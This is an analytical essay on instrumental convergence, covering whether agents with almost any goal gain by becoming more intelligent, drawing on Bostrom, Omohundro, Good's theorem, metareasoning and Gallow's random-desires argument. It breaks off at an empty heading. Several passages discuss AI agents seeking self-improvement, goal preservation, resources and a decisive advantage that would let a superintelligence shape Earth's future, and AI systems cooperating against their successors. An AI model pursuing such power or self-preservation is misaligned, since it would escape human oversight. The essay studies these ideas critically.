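# Is intelligence the best means to almost any goal, and what does evolution's record show?

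## The claim, the evolutionary objection and the terms of the dispute

Many writers on artificial agents hold that an agent with almost any goal has reason to become more intelligent, and some hold that nothing is a better use of its resources. Critics answer that natural selection has shaped living things for billions of years but produced high intelligence in very few of them.

In this debate, an agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. A gardener whose final goal is for her family to eat well also wants a spade, a water butt and a mild April, but only because they help her grow vegetables. If a neighbour regularly gave her enough vegetables, she could stop caring about all three.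 Instrumental convergence, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists cognitive enhancement, meaning any change that raises an agent's own cognitive ability, among these shared goals, along with self-preservation, better technology and more resources.

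### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Some authors use "intelligence" for the ability to achieve goals, whatever that ability consists of. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as memory and reasoning, and they decline to list which capacities an agent needs. Their formal version gives each agent π a score:

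Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels in one environment but fails in nearly all others, so its score is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

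If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the claim that intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals is true by definition. It is also empty, because no fact about brains, animals or computers could count against it and it doesn't help an agent decide what to learn, buy or build. Strong legs, a full bank account and loyal friends all raise the ability to achieve goals, so a loose use of the definition makes them all parts of intelligence. The definition also removes the evolutionary objection. Legg and Hutter remark in passing that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. In that case, selection has produced intelligence in abundance.

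The formula still has a little content because it averages results across environments. A higher score means better results on the weighted average, but not necessarily in any one environment. An agent that cared only about winning at chess would do worse if it exchanged Deep Blue's program for the table-keeping one, even though its score would rise.

The other, narrower meaning is cognitive ability, which is skill at learning, predicting and planning, as distinct from strength, wealth, tools or allies. Bostrom describes intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to this. From here on, "intelligence" means cognitive ability. This definition leaves open whether an agent gains by having more of it, since another trait, such as longer legs, might have helped it more.

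Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics, has repeatedly argued for this distinction. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, Vinding (2017) disputes the remark that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He answers that a competent head on a body without arms or legs will not get away from a lion. He credits the human advantage to a set of tools: upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that can acquire culture.

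Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a longer critique of an essay by Lukas Gloor, describes how an argument can switch between the two meanings. A writer defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, points to a system whose cognitive abilities are growing, and concludes that its ability to achieve goals in general is growing at the same rate. Vinding asks the reader to imagine that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster and power stations would deliver no more energy. Engineers could improve the machines sooner than before, but many machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physically possible, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Vinding grants that the cleverer population would make faster progress, so his example bears on how much extra cognition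 helps and how soon, and is consistent with the view that it helps.

Even when "intelligence" refers only to cognition, its meaning varies. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the opening post of a series on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, finds three uses there: the ability to do most of the mental tasks humans do, a single quantity of general mental power, and skill at prediction and planning. The post objects that Bostrom needs different uses at different steps. A machine that outdoes humans at all their mental tasks will outdo them at designing machines, but runaway growth in its intelligence requires a single quantity that can grow, which a bundle of separate skills doesn't provide. One reader commented that a machine could improve several skills at once, and that a few underlying abilities might account for most of human reasoning. That reply seems fair, though it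 replaces a question of definition with a guess about how minds work.

Those who think intelligence matters most can accept the narrower meaning. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Humans have outdone both in metal vehicles they designed, with no special instinct for either kind of diving. The page calls a mind more general to the extent that it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. It compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even help design another town's streets. "Steering" sounds much like achieving goals, but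 Alice and Beth differ in how they learn, which is a matter of cognition. According to the page, though, nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Vinding's list of tools also applies to the falcon and whale examples, because people needed hands, speech and centuries of accumulated technique to build the vehicles.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, count a system as generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to achieve many different goals in many different environments, so physical advantages such as strong legs do not count. They deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale, because any overall score has to weight some goals and environments above others, and two equally plausible weightings can give very different results. Legg and Hutter concede a version of this problem, since their formula can rank agents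 differently depending on which computer is used to measure program length. "More intelligent" is therefore shorthand for better at some particular kind of learning, prediction or planning, and an agent may improve at one while getting worse at another.

### The useful, worthwhile and best claims

The thesis that agents have reason to become more intelligent has three versions, from weakest to strongest. The "useful" claim is that more intelligence would help. The "worthwhile" claim is that it would help enough to justify the resources it takes. The "best" claim is that becoming more intelligent is better than any other use of those resources.

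Suppose the gardener can pay €100 for a course in forecasting frost and planning her sowing, which would add 30 kilograms of vegetables to her year's harvest. The course is useful because it adds to the harvest, and worthwhile because €100 would buy only 20 kilograms at the market. If it added only 10 kilograms, it would be useful but not worthwhile. A cold frame, a glass-topped box that shelters seedlings, also costs €100 but would add 50 kilograms, so the course is not the best use of her money.

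In general, let g be the extra goal achievement that the enhancement brings, c what the same resources would yield if the agent kept them, and a what their best alternative use would yield. The useful claim is that g > 0, the worthwhile claim that g > c, and the best claim that g > a. Keeping the resources is one of the alternatives, so a is at least c, and c is at least zero. If the best claim holds for an agent, the other two therefore hold as well, but intelligence can be useful without being worthwhile or best. Each claim must also specify whether it covers this gardener, most agents, or agents with almost any goal, because evidence for one scope may not carry over to a wider one.

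*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, questions an assumption close to the best claim, that one of the best ways to achieve a goal in a particular field is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. In its example, minds have social, spatial and scientific skills, each scored up to 100, and a mind's power is the product of its three scores. Three designs that take equal effort to build score (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided design is the most powerful, even though multiplication penalises low scores. The figures are invented, and the all-rounder would win under other assumptions about effort. Whether breadth is worth building, like whether intelligence as a whole is, therefore depends on how much effort it takes.

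### Dividing a budget

Agents can usually divide their resources among several purchases. The marginal return on a resource is how much the next unit of it advances the agent's goal. The table gives the gardener's marginal returns, in kilograms of vegetables, for each successive €100.

| Use of the money | First €100 | Second €100 | Third €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Cold frames | 50 | 25 | 12 |
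| Market vegetables | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With €400, the gardener gets the most by buying one cold frame, then one course, then a second frame, and spending the last €100 at the market, for 125 kilograms in all. A second course would add only 15 kilograms, while the same money buys 20 at the market. Four courses would yield less than 60 kilograms in total. The rule is to spend on cognition until its marginal return falls to that of the next best use. The best claim can therefore change from false to true for the same agent, since a course is the right use of the gardener's second €100 but not of her first.

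The rule gives the right division when returns diminish, as they do in the table. When returns rise, an agent that stops at the first disappointing result may miss a larger gain further on. An agent must also count indirect gains, such as a gardener getting more out of her cold frames because she plans better. In much of the disagreement about artificial agents, enthusiasts expect intelligence to raise the return on everything else, including further intelligence, and sceptics expect the returns to dwindle. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), another LessWrong post, raises the budget question for a perfectly rational machine. If each further gain in intelligence takes too much time and computation, the machine might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it has, or to invest in more efficient sensors. Vinding similarly argues that the hardware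 and energy used to run teams of simulated researchers could instead run the design programs and simulations on which innovation also depends.

### Natural selection, fitness and trade-offs

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. *The selfish machine*, an online essay on evolution and AI, lists them as variation in traits, heritability of traits, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on those traits. Suppose the beetles in a wood differ in shell thickness, thick-shelled parents tend to have thick-shelled young, and birds eat fewer of the thick-shelled beetles. Thick shells will then become more common over generations, though no beetle or breeder aimed at that result.

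Natural selection favours fitness, which is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes. Fitness is expected rather than actual success because luck also affects the outcome, and a falling branch may kill even the fittest beetle. Fitness has little to do with health or talent as such. A mule may be strong, clever and long-lived, but its fitness is close to nil because mules are almost always sterile. Klaus Brehm, a developmental biologist at the University of Würzburg, told *Nautilus* for *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) that evolution does not necessarily maximise complexity or intelligence, but optimises organisms for reproductive success in a particular niche.

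A trade-off is a case in which improving one trait makes another worse. A beetle that puts more of its food into its shell has less left for eggs. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) illustrates nature's economy with a story about Henry Ford, who is supposed to have sent inspectors round American scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left in them, and Ford ordered that future kingpins be made to a lower standard. Selection can have the same effect without anyone deciding on it. A thicker shell spreads only while the young it saves outnumber the eggs lost to building it, so beetles can end up with much thinner shells than they could physically grow. Nervous tissue is subject to the same trade-off, because it takes a great deal of energy to build and run. Fitness has the same role here as kilograms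 of vegetables have for the gardener, except that nothing in the process is aiming for it.

### Robustness and autonomy

Two other properties compete with intelligence for an organism's resources. Robustness is the capacity to keep working despite damage, error or changed conditions. A ship with watertight compartments stays afloat when one floods, but in a fire it may be no safer than other ships, so anyone who calls a system robust has to say what it is robust against.

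Autonomy has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it is the capacity to act without supervision, which a robot lawnmower has. In the stronger sense, an autonomous system also maintains, repairs and supplies itself. The mower does not, because somebody else has to sharpen its blades, replace its battery and pay for its electricity. Dandelions have no brain, but they are autonomous in the stronger sense because they make their own food and grow back from a piece of root.

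Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, ties autonomy in this stronger sense to dependence on the environment. An organism's surroundings matter to it because it can continually produce and maintain itself only by drawing on them. *The Resource Frame*, an essay on what AI does not inherit from evolution, points out that an organism that fails to maintain itself does not pass on its genes, and that the cognitive capacities of animals exist because they supported behaviour that served survival and reproduction.

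The evolutionary argument starts from the observation that high intelligence is rare among organisms, while robustness and self-maintenance are everywhere. On this argument, natural selection would have favoured greater intelligence far more often if its benefits usually outweighed its disadvantages, so the benefits must seldom be large enough.

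## Bostrom's argument that most agents should want more intelligence

The best-known arguments for wanting more intelligence come from a short conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and a few paragraphs by Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom built on the idea but avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge. He gave the example of people who have good reasons to file their tax returns but would not normally be said to have a drive to do so.

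### Omohundro: an improvement pays off for life

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot does whatever it expects to serve that goal best, and it can change its own software or hardware. Most actions affect a single game, but a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning improves its play in every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to look for such changes. The reasoning doesn't depend on chess, and Omohundro expects almost every sufficiently powerful system to behave the same way.

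A later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), considers the resources an agent must spend to discover and install a more efficient method. The agent spends them once and benefits for the rest of its life, so the sooner it does this, the longer it benefits. The post also describes what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, under which an agent should divide its resources among its parts so that one more unit would contribute equally in any of them. The gardener divided her €400 by the same rule. The rule treats intelligence like any other part, so a chess robot with a brilliant search algorithm and an unreliable power supply should fix the power supply.

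In the talk, Omohundro also compares self-improvement with natural selection. Competing species evolve ways to exploit each other's irrational behaviour, and selection then tends to remove that behaviour, but only where a competitor is already exploiting it. A system that examines its own design could also correct weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, if the correction does not take too many resources. Selection may therefore miss improvements that a designed agent would have reason to make. However, the agent would also use resources searching for weaknesses, and many of those it found might never have harmed it.

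### Bostrom's three steps

In section 2.3 of *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom briefly argues that more intelligence and rationality tend to improve an agent's decisions, which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He concludes that we should expect many types of agent to adopt cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal.

This reasoning applies to almost any final goal. One of Bostrom's imaginary machines has the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another has the sole goal of calculating the decimals of pi. Both have to choose among possible actions, and skill at prediction and planning would help either of them choose better. So far, the argument supports the claim that intelligence is useful. Its first two steps leave out what an agent must give up to become more intelligent, and the third gives a reason for seeking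 more intelligence that other reasons may outweigh.

A summary of Bostrom's argument, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), compares convergent goals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "good tricks". Eyesight is one such trick. It is useful in nearly all environments, and lineages with very different histories have evolved it repeatedly. The comparison invites the evolutionary objection, because high intelligence has not evolved repeatedly in this way and so does not look like a good trick, at least for organisms. The summary also includes a distinction that weakens the objection. Evolution has one overarching goal in many environments, while Bostrom's thesis covers agents with many different goals. Evidence from organisms therefore bears most directly on agents whose situation resembles theirs.

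### Why free information does not hurt on average

Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for much the same reasons, and decision theory supports this with a proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) identifies a neglected 1931 paper as another forerunner.

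The theorem concerns agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. It expects to do better if there is any chance the observation will improve its choice.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet on a racehorse called Red Rum. A winning bet earns a profit of $1 and a losing one costs $1. If the horse has an even chance of winning, betting and staying out are both worth nothing on average. A tipster then offers a free forecast. He predicts a win half the time, and the horse's chance is 70 percent when he does and 30 percent when he doesn't. Someone who listens will bet only after a favourable forecast. That bet is worth 40 cents on average, and favourable forecasts come half the time, so the tip is worth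 20 cents. If the horse's chance were instead 90 percent after one forecast and 60 percent after the other, the listener would bet in either case and the tip would be worth nothing.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let g(k, j) be what act j contributes to expected utility in the case where the observation has result k, counting how probable that result is. An agent that chooses first must pick one act for all results, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each. The theorem follows from the inequality

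Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The left side, the value of looking first, cannot be smaller than the right, because an agent that has looked can still do what it would have done without looking. Ahmed and Salow compare a government that sets the best tax regime for each state separately with one that must impose a single regime on the whole country. The first government can do at least as well, since it can choose the same regime everywhere. The agent can still have bad luck, because the tipster may be wrong about a particular race. The theorem shows only that listening is a good policy when judged in advance.

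### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only when an observation is "free", which according to Ahmed and Salow means that it has no cost in money, time or opportunity. It therefore does not imply that people should read everything on a subject before writing about it. The observation must also not change the situation. Skyrms gives an example from a film in which Abbott has Costello keep a match dry for a crucial moment. Costello lights the match to make sure it is dry, which uses it up.

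Other people may react to what the agent learns. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off. For instance, someone may do better without a medical test if their insurer would see the result. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, noting that the usual models assume that agents are not transparent to one another. These models also assume that knowledge matters only as a means, but a person may not want to know how a film ends.

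The agent must also trust its later self to draw the right conclusions and act on them. Skyrms imagines two people who have no reason to want information: a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst option.

Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure. A clock has no marks and a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. Anyone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. For 60 cents each, a person may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she gives each an even chance, so she buys neither. If the hand points to 53 and she glances at it, she can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so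 she buys the even ticket and loses. If the hand points to an even position, she buys the odd ticket and also loses. She can foresee this, so she should not look. The example assumes that after a glance she considers all three positions equally likely. If she thought the middle one likely enough, looking would help her.

Whether an agent should want free information also depends on its decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a subject can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if an experimenter predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news of performing it would be. Skyrms supposes that the experimenter offers a free peek into the opaque box, and that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get the offer.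 An evidential decision theorist knows that if he looked, he would take both boxes whatever he saw. That would be evidence that the opaque box was empty, so he turns down the peek. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities may also do better to avoid free evidence under the existing decision theories for such agents.

The philosopher Wheeler reports the traditional answer to such cases, which is that learning brings a hidden loss in every apparent exception. This explains the match and the insurer well. It explains the clock less well, because the glance takes neither money nor effort and does its harm by misleading. Ahmed and Salow advise instead that agents make their actions depend on the answer to a question, and look when looking is a way to do that. The original theorem still holds for an agent that perceives accurately, reasons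 correctly and is not being watched.

### From better information to better thinking

Good's theorem is about evidence, whereas cognitive enhancement changes what an agent can do with its evidence. The ideal agent in the proof gains nothing by thinking harder because, unlike real agents, it has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports.

Skyrms shows that the theorem survives this change. He considers someone who makes no new observation and merely thinks about a subject, with unpredictable results. She still expects to gain as long as she regards the coming change of mind as learning. Formally, for any claim q and any probability p that she might end up giving it,

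Pr(q | my final probability for q is p) = p

A walker about to study a map meets this condition. Supposing that the map will leave her 80 percent sure that the left-hand path is shorter, she now considers it 80 percent likely to be shorter. She would not trust the opinions she will hold after a bottle of whisky in the same way. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) similarly describes the original theorem as a Bayesian agent's trust in a better-informed version of itself, and connects it with the hope that agents can trust smarter versions of themselves.

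An agent must also trust that its smarter self will want the same things. Salib (2024) bases an objection on this point in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. If a machine that makes paper clips builds a more capable successor with a copy of its own goal, and that goal gives each machine credit only for the clips it makes itself, the successor will compete with its maker for steel and will probably win. Salib, a law professor, argues that improved systems threaten their originals for the same reasons that they threaten people. He concludes that a machine that can improve itself will probably refrain if it learns to recognise this danger before it learns to control its successors' goals. He also thinks that such machines could cooperate to resist an arms race.

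Omohundro and Bostrom, whom Salib is answering, both saw the danger that self-improvement could change a system's goals. Omohundro warned that even a subtle change to those goals would ruin the system's whole future by its present standards, and he expected systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. Bostrom counts keeping one's final goals intact as a separate convergent goal, in a sense more fundamental than survival. Salib goes further and treats the danger as a likely reason to decline improvement altogether. His objection is strongest when the improvement means building or retraining a whole mind. It applies much less to smaller enhancements, such as the gardener's course on frost, which will not make her stop caring whether her family eats well.

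An agent can also gain by refining its goals through reflection, without replacing them. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They think they must fight over it or split it, until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has positive expected value if the agent thinks it might reveal a difference in value, and if the agent now values each option as much as it expects to after reflection. The second condition is the counterpart for values of Skyrms's condition on beliefs. It excludes the case that worries Salib, in which the agent expects its later self to judge by alien standards.

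### The cost of thinking

Thinking takes time and energy, so even a thought that would improve a decision may not be worth having. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, estimates how much computation perfect rationality would take. If an agent can receive S different sensory inputs and perform A different actions at each of N steps, a straightforward calculation of the best action takes a number of operations proportional to N · Sᴺ · Aᴺ. With only two inputs and two actions, this comes to about 10 million for a ten-step plan and about 22 trillion for a twenty-step plan, so real agents must approximate. Omohundro holds that the best design depends on how much computing power an agent has. Agents with very little do best with fixed responses to stimuli, much like reflexes. As computing power grows, the best design moves through simple learning and memory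 to deliberation and eventually full rationality.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the choice of when to think as a decision problem. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their value of computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats the comparison. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this approach to work from 1968 that drew on the theory of information value, and reports that Russell and Wefald applied their version to the board game Othello with encouraging results.

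Suppose an agent that can earn one unit an hour has to choose between two jobs. Job A will bring 10 units. Job B has a one in five chance of bringing 16 and will otherwise bring 6, and an hour of calculation would settle which. Without the calculation, the agent should take job A. With it, the agent has a one in five chance of switching to job B and gaining 6 units. The average gain is 1.2 units, slightly more than the 1 unit the agent could have earned in that hour, so the calculation is just worth doing. If the chance were one in ten, the average gain would be 0.6 and the agent should take job A without calculating. Looking only one computation ahead can mislead. For example, a chess player may learn nothing from considering a capture until she has also considered the reply. The definition therefore counts the whole continuation.

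The same trade-off applies to language models, whose designers can let them reason for longer or shorter periods. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) starts by contrasting a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle, who must react quickly, with someone choosing a retirement investment, who must deliberate slowly. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results all lengthen a task, so each is worthwhile only if it helps the agent carry out the task. These agents also depart from Russell and Wefald's picture, in which computation has no effect on the outside world. An agent may have to act on the interface to see what is there, so looking can change the situation, as it did with Costello's match. On this view, longer reasoning helps a model when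 the likely improvement in its next action outweighs the harm from the delay, and hurts when it only delays an action the model would have taken anyway. How often each happens has to be measured and can't be settled by the argument alone.

A more intelligent agent may use fewer resources for each computation or learn more from it, but it still has to weigh the benefit of further computation against the resources required and decide when to stop.

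### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom immediately qualifies his argument in several ways. One is that some improvements in rationality are useless to the agent. Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60 percent likely and a dry day is also 60 percent likely. A bookmaker could sell him two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it stays dry. He would spend $1.20 and be certain to get back only $1. But Bostrom says that people who never meet such bookmakers, or who never bet, lose little by having inconsistent beliefs, and they save the effort of sorting them out.

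An agent that can get reliable expert advice may be indifferent to its own intelligence and knowledge. According to the IEET summary, people outsource their thinking all the time, which is one of the reasons they are building AI. Learning also takes time and effort, and larger minds need more storage and processing. An agent may therefore prefer to know less and be less intelligent. Bostrom cites the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock.

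Another exception is an agent whose final goals include being ignorant of certain facts. Social exceptions arise when an agent has to make commitments that others can believe, give a good impression, or respect other people's wishes about what it knows. For example, a shopkeeper is safer not knowing the combination to the safe if robbers know that the shopkeeper can't open it. Bostrom adds that all these exceptions often apply to humans, and that the social ones often matter more to people than simple cognitive gains.

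The exceptions weaken the three claims in different ways. Good advice can shrink the gain from enhancement to almost nothing, which casts doubt even on the claim that enhancement is useful. If enhancement takes too many resources, it may be useful but not worthwhile. Strategic reasons can make enhancement leave the agent worse off, so that the agent would refuse it even if it were free.

### An agent with 100 hours

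Suppose an agent has 100 hours and makes one unit an hour. It can spend 20 hours studying, which raises its rate by 30 percent, or 20 hours building a machine, which raises its rate by 40 percent. If it does both, the improvements multiply, and it works at 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82 units an hour for the remaining time. The table gives its total output and that of an otherwise identical agent with 1,000 hours.

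| Plan | Output in 100 hours | Output in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Work only | 100 | 1,000 |
| Study, then work | 104 | 1,274 |
| Build the machine, then work | 112 | 1,372 |
| Do both, then work | 109.2 | 1,747.2 |

With 100 hours, the agent produces 100 units without study or the machine, 104 with study alone, 112 with the machine alone, and 109.2 with both. Study is therefore better than doing neither, but the machine alone is best. With 1,000 hours, the agent should both study and get the machine.

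The best choice depends mostly on how much time the agent has. With H hours available, study alone yields 1.3 × (H − 20), which exceeds H only when H is more than about 87. The machine makes up for the time it takes after 70 hours, and doing both beats the machine alone from about 107. An agent with less than 70 hours should do neither and start work. This illustrates Omohundro's point about one-time costs and its converse, that an agent with little time left has little reason to improve itself.

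Whether study is worthwhile also depends on the alternatives. As a single investment, study never beats the machine, however long the horizon, because both take 20 hours and the machine adds more. A long horizon only makes study worth doing in addition to the machine. If the agent could instead get the same 30 percent improvement by paying an expert 5 units, it would make 130 units in its 100 hours and have 125 left after the fee, more than from any plan in the table. It would then have no reason to study for that improvement.

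Study and the machine are complements when having one makes the other more valuable. They are complements at 1,000 hours, where study adds 274 units on its own and about 375 to an agent that has the machine. At 100 hours, study adds 4 units on its own but takes away 2.8 from an agent with the machine, because both take up scarce time. They become complements at about 157 hours.

So far study has improved only the agent's ordinary work. Suppose it also makes the agent 30 percent faster at building the machine. The agent then studies for 20 hours, builds the machine in about 15.4 hours and works for the remaining 64.6, producing about 117.6 units. Doing both is now the best plan even with 100 hours. Enthusiasts for intelligence count on this indirect gain, and its size depends on how well what an agent learns carries over to its other work.

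### The special case

Bostrom singles out one situation in which cognitive enhancement could enormously increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals. The agent's final goals must be fairly unbounded, like those of a machine that values every additional paper clip. The agent must also be in a position to become the first superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, which might give it a decisive advantage over all rivals. It could then shape the future of Earth-originating life, and the resources it could reach in space, to suit its preferences. "At least in this special case", he writes, a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on enhancement.

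In the example's terms, such an agent has an immense horizon, and its study would improve almost everything it did afterwards. Its opportunity also depends on its position, and Bostrom notes that if competitors have already secured the resources of space, a late starter may have none left to claim. An agent's goals alone therefore do not put it in the special case, since two machines with the same unbounded goal may benefit by very different amounts from more intelligence if one starts years after the other.

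Even in this case, "very high" value does not make enhancement the best means to an agent's goals. An agent about to become the first superintelligence might gain more by putting its next unit of effort into guarding its power supply or making sure that its goals survive the change. In other cases, Bostrom expects many types of agent to have some reason to enhance their cognition, though his exceptions allow that some will have little or no reason. He does not claim that enhancement is generally the best use of an agent's resources. He also leaves open what share of possible agents "many" covers. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has questioned the convergence thesis on this point by considering agents with randomly chosen desires.

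## Gallow's test with randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests how widely Bostrom's thesis holds by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent who always acts rationally but whose desires nobody knows. She might want to calculate the digits of pi, or to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. Gallow treats her desires as a random draw from all the desires an agent could have, and asks whether she is still more likely to make some choices than others. If agents with almost any goal had reason to improve their minds, Sia should usually choose to improve hers. Gallow finds no general tendency for her to do so.

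### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

Gallow starts by noting that something may be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Bostrom's thesis conflates the two. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. He also imagines a Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If she were already cleverer, she might find a shorter route, but stopping to improve her mind would only delay the delivery.

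"Valuable to have" corresponds to the useful claim, but "rational to pursue" is more demanding. A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. If Sia can do only one thing at a time, enhancement must therefore have higher expected utility than anything else she could do, as the best claim requires. An agent that can divide its resources may pursue several things at once, as the gardener did with her cold frames and her course.

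Some people have suggested to Gallow that enhancement would have such small downsides for a superintelligence that it would be worth having anyway. He answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about Sia's desires. This seems only half right, because although Sia's desires determine how much a delay matters, how long an upgrade takes depends on her abilities. Even the Sia who is fetching milk should accept an upgrade that takes a millisecond and shortens her trip by a minute.

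Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. One candidate is making the goal more likely to be achieved. That works for a desire for a quart of milk, which is either satisfied or not, but less well for a desire for as many paper clips as possible. Gallow uses expected utility, which can handle both.

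### Drawing the desires

Formally, Sia's desires give a number to each possible world, meaning each complete way that things could turn out. The more she would like a world, the higher its number. Gallow makes three main assumptions about the draw:

- Every world has the same expected number, μ.
- A number some distance above μ is as likely as one the same distance below it.
- The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

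The description of a world includes what Sia does in it, so she can like or dislike an act for its own sake. Gallow thinks this is realistic, since a Sia who loves calculating pi may not want to take a break from it for any reason.

From these assumptions he proves his Proposition 3, which says that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Every set of desires has a mirror image, in which each world that was above μ is the same distance below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses Sia's preference between the two acts and is just as likely to be drawn. For example, if Sia can either upgrade her memory or paint a fence, she is as likely to prefer painting the fence as upgrading her memory.

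With three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to come out on top, even though every pair is evenly matched. Proposition 4 adds the assumption that all the numbers follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It says that Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. Gallow measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities:

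‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the probability of one world that the act might bring about. An act whose outcome is certain scores 1, the highest possible score. An act with two equally likely outcomes scores √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71, and one with four equally likely outcomes scores √(4 × 1/16), or 0.5.

The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, so Sia's likes and dislikes partly cancel out, whereas the value of a certain act depends on a single world and is more often very high or very low. This spread makes Sia more likely to choose a certain act, because Sia chooses only the act with the highest value, and it makes no difference whether a rejected act came second or last. If two acts have certain outcomes and a third has four equally likely ones, then on Gallow's assumptions Sia has about a 36 percent chance of choosing each certain act and about a 28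 percent chance of choosing the uncertain one.

Gallow also proves that when Sia has n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three acts, this minimum is 25 percent. An act that leaves nearly everything to chance comes close to the minimum, because its value is almost always near μ and Sia chooses it only when the other two acts both have values below μ. With ten acts, the minimum is about 0.2 percent, compared with 10 percent if all were equally likely, so unpredictability can matter a lot when there are many options.

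Gallow sees no reason to think that enhancement generally leaves less to chance than other acts. It may well leave more, since Sia doesn't know what choices she will make once her mind has improved. If so, the bias counts against enhancement.

### Choices that lead to more choices

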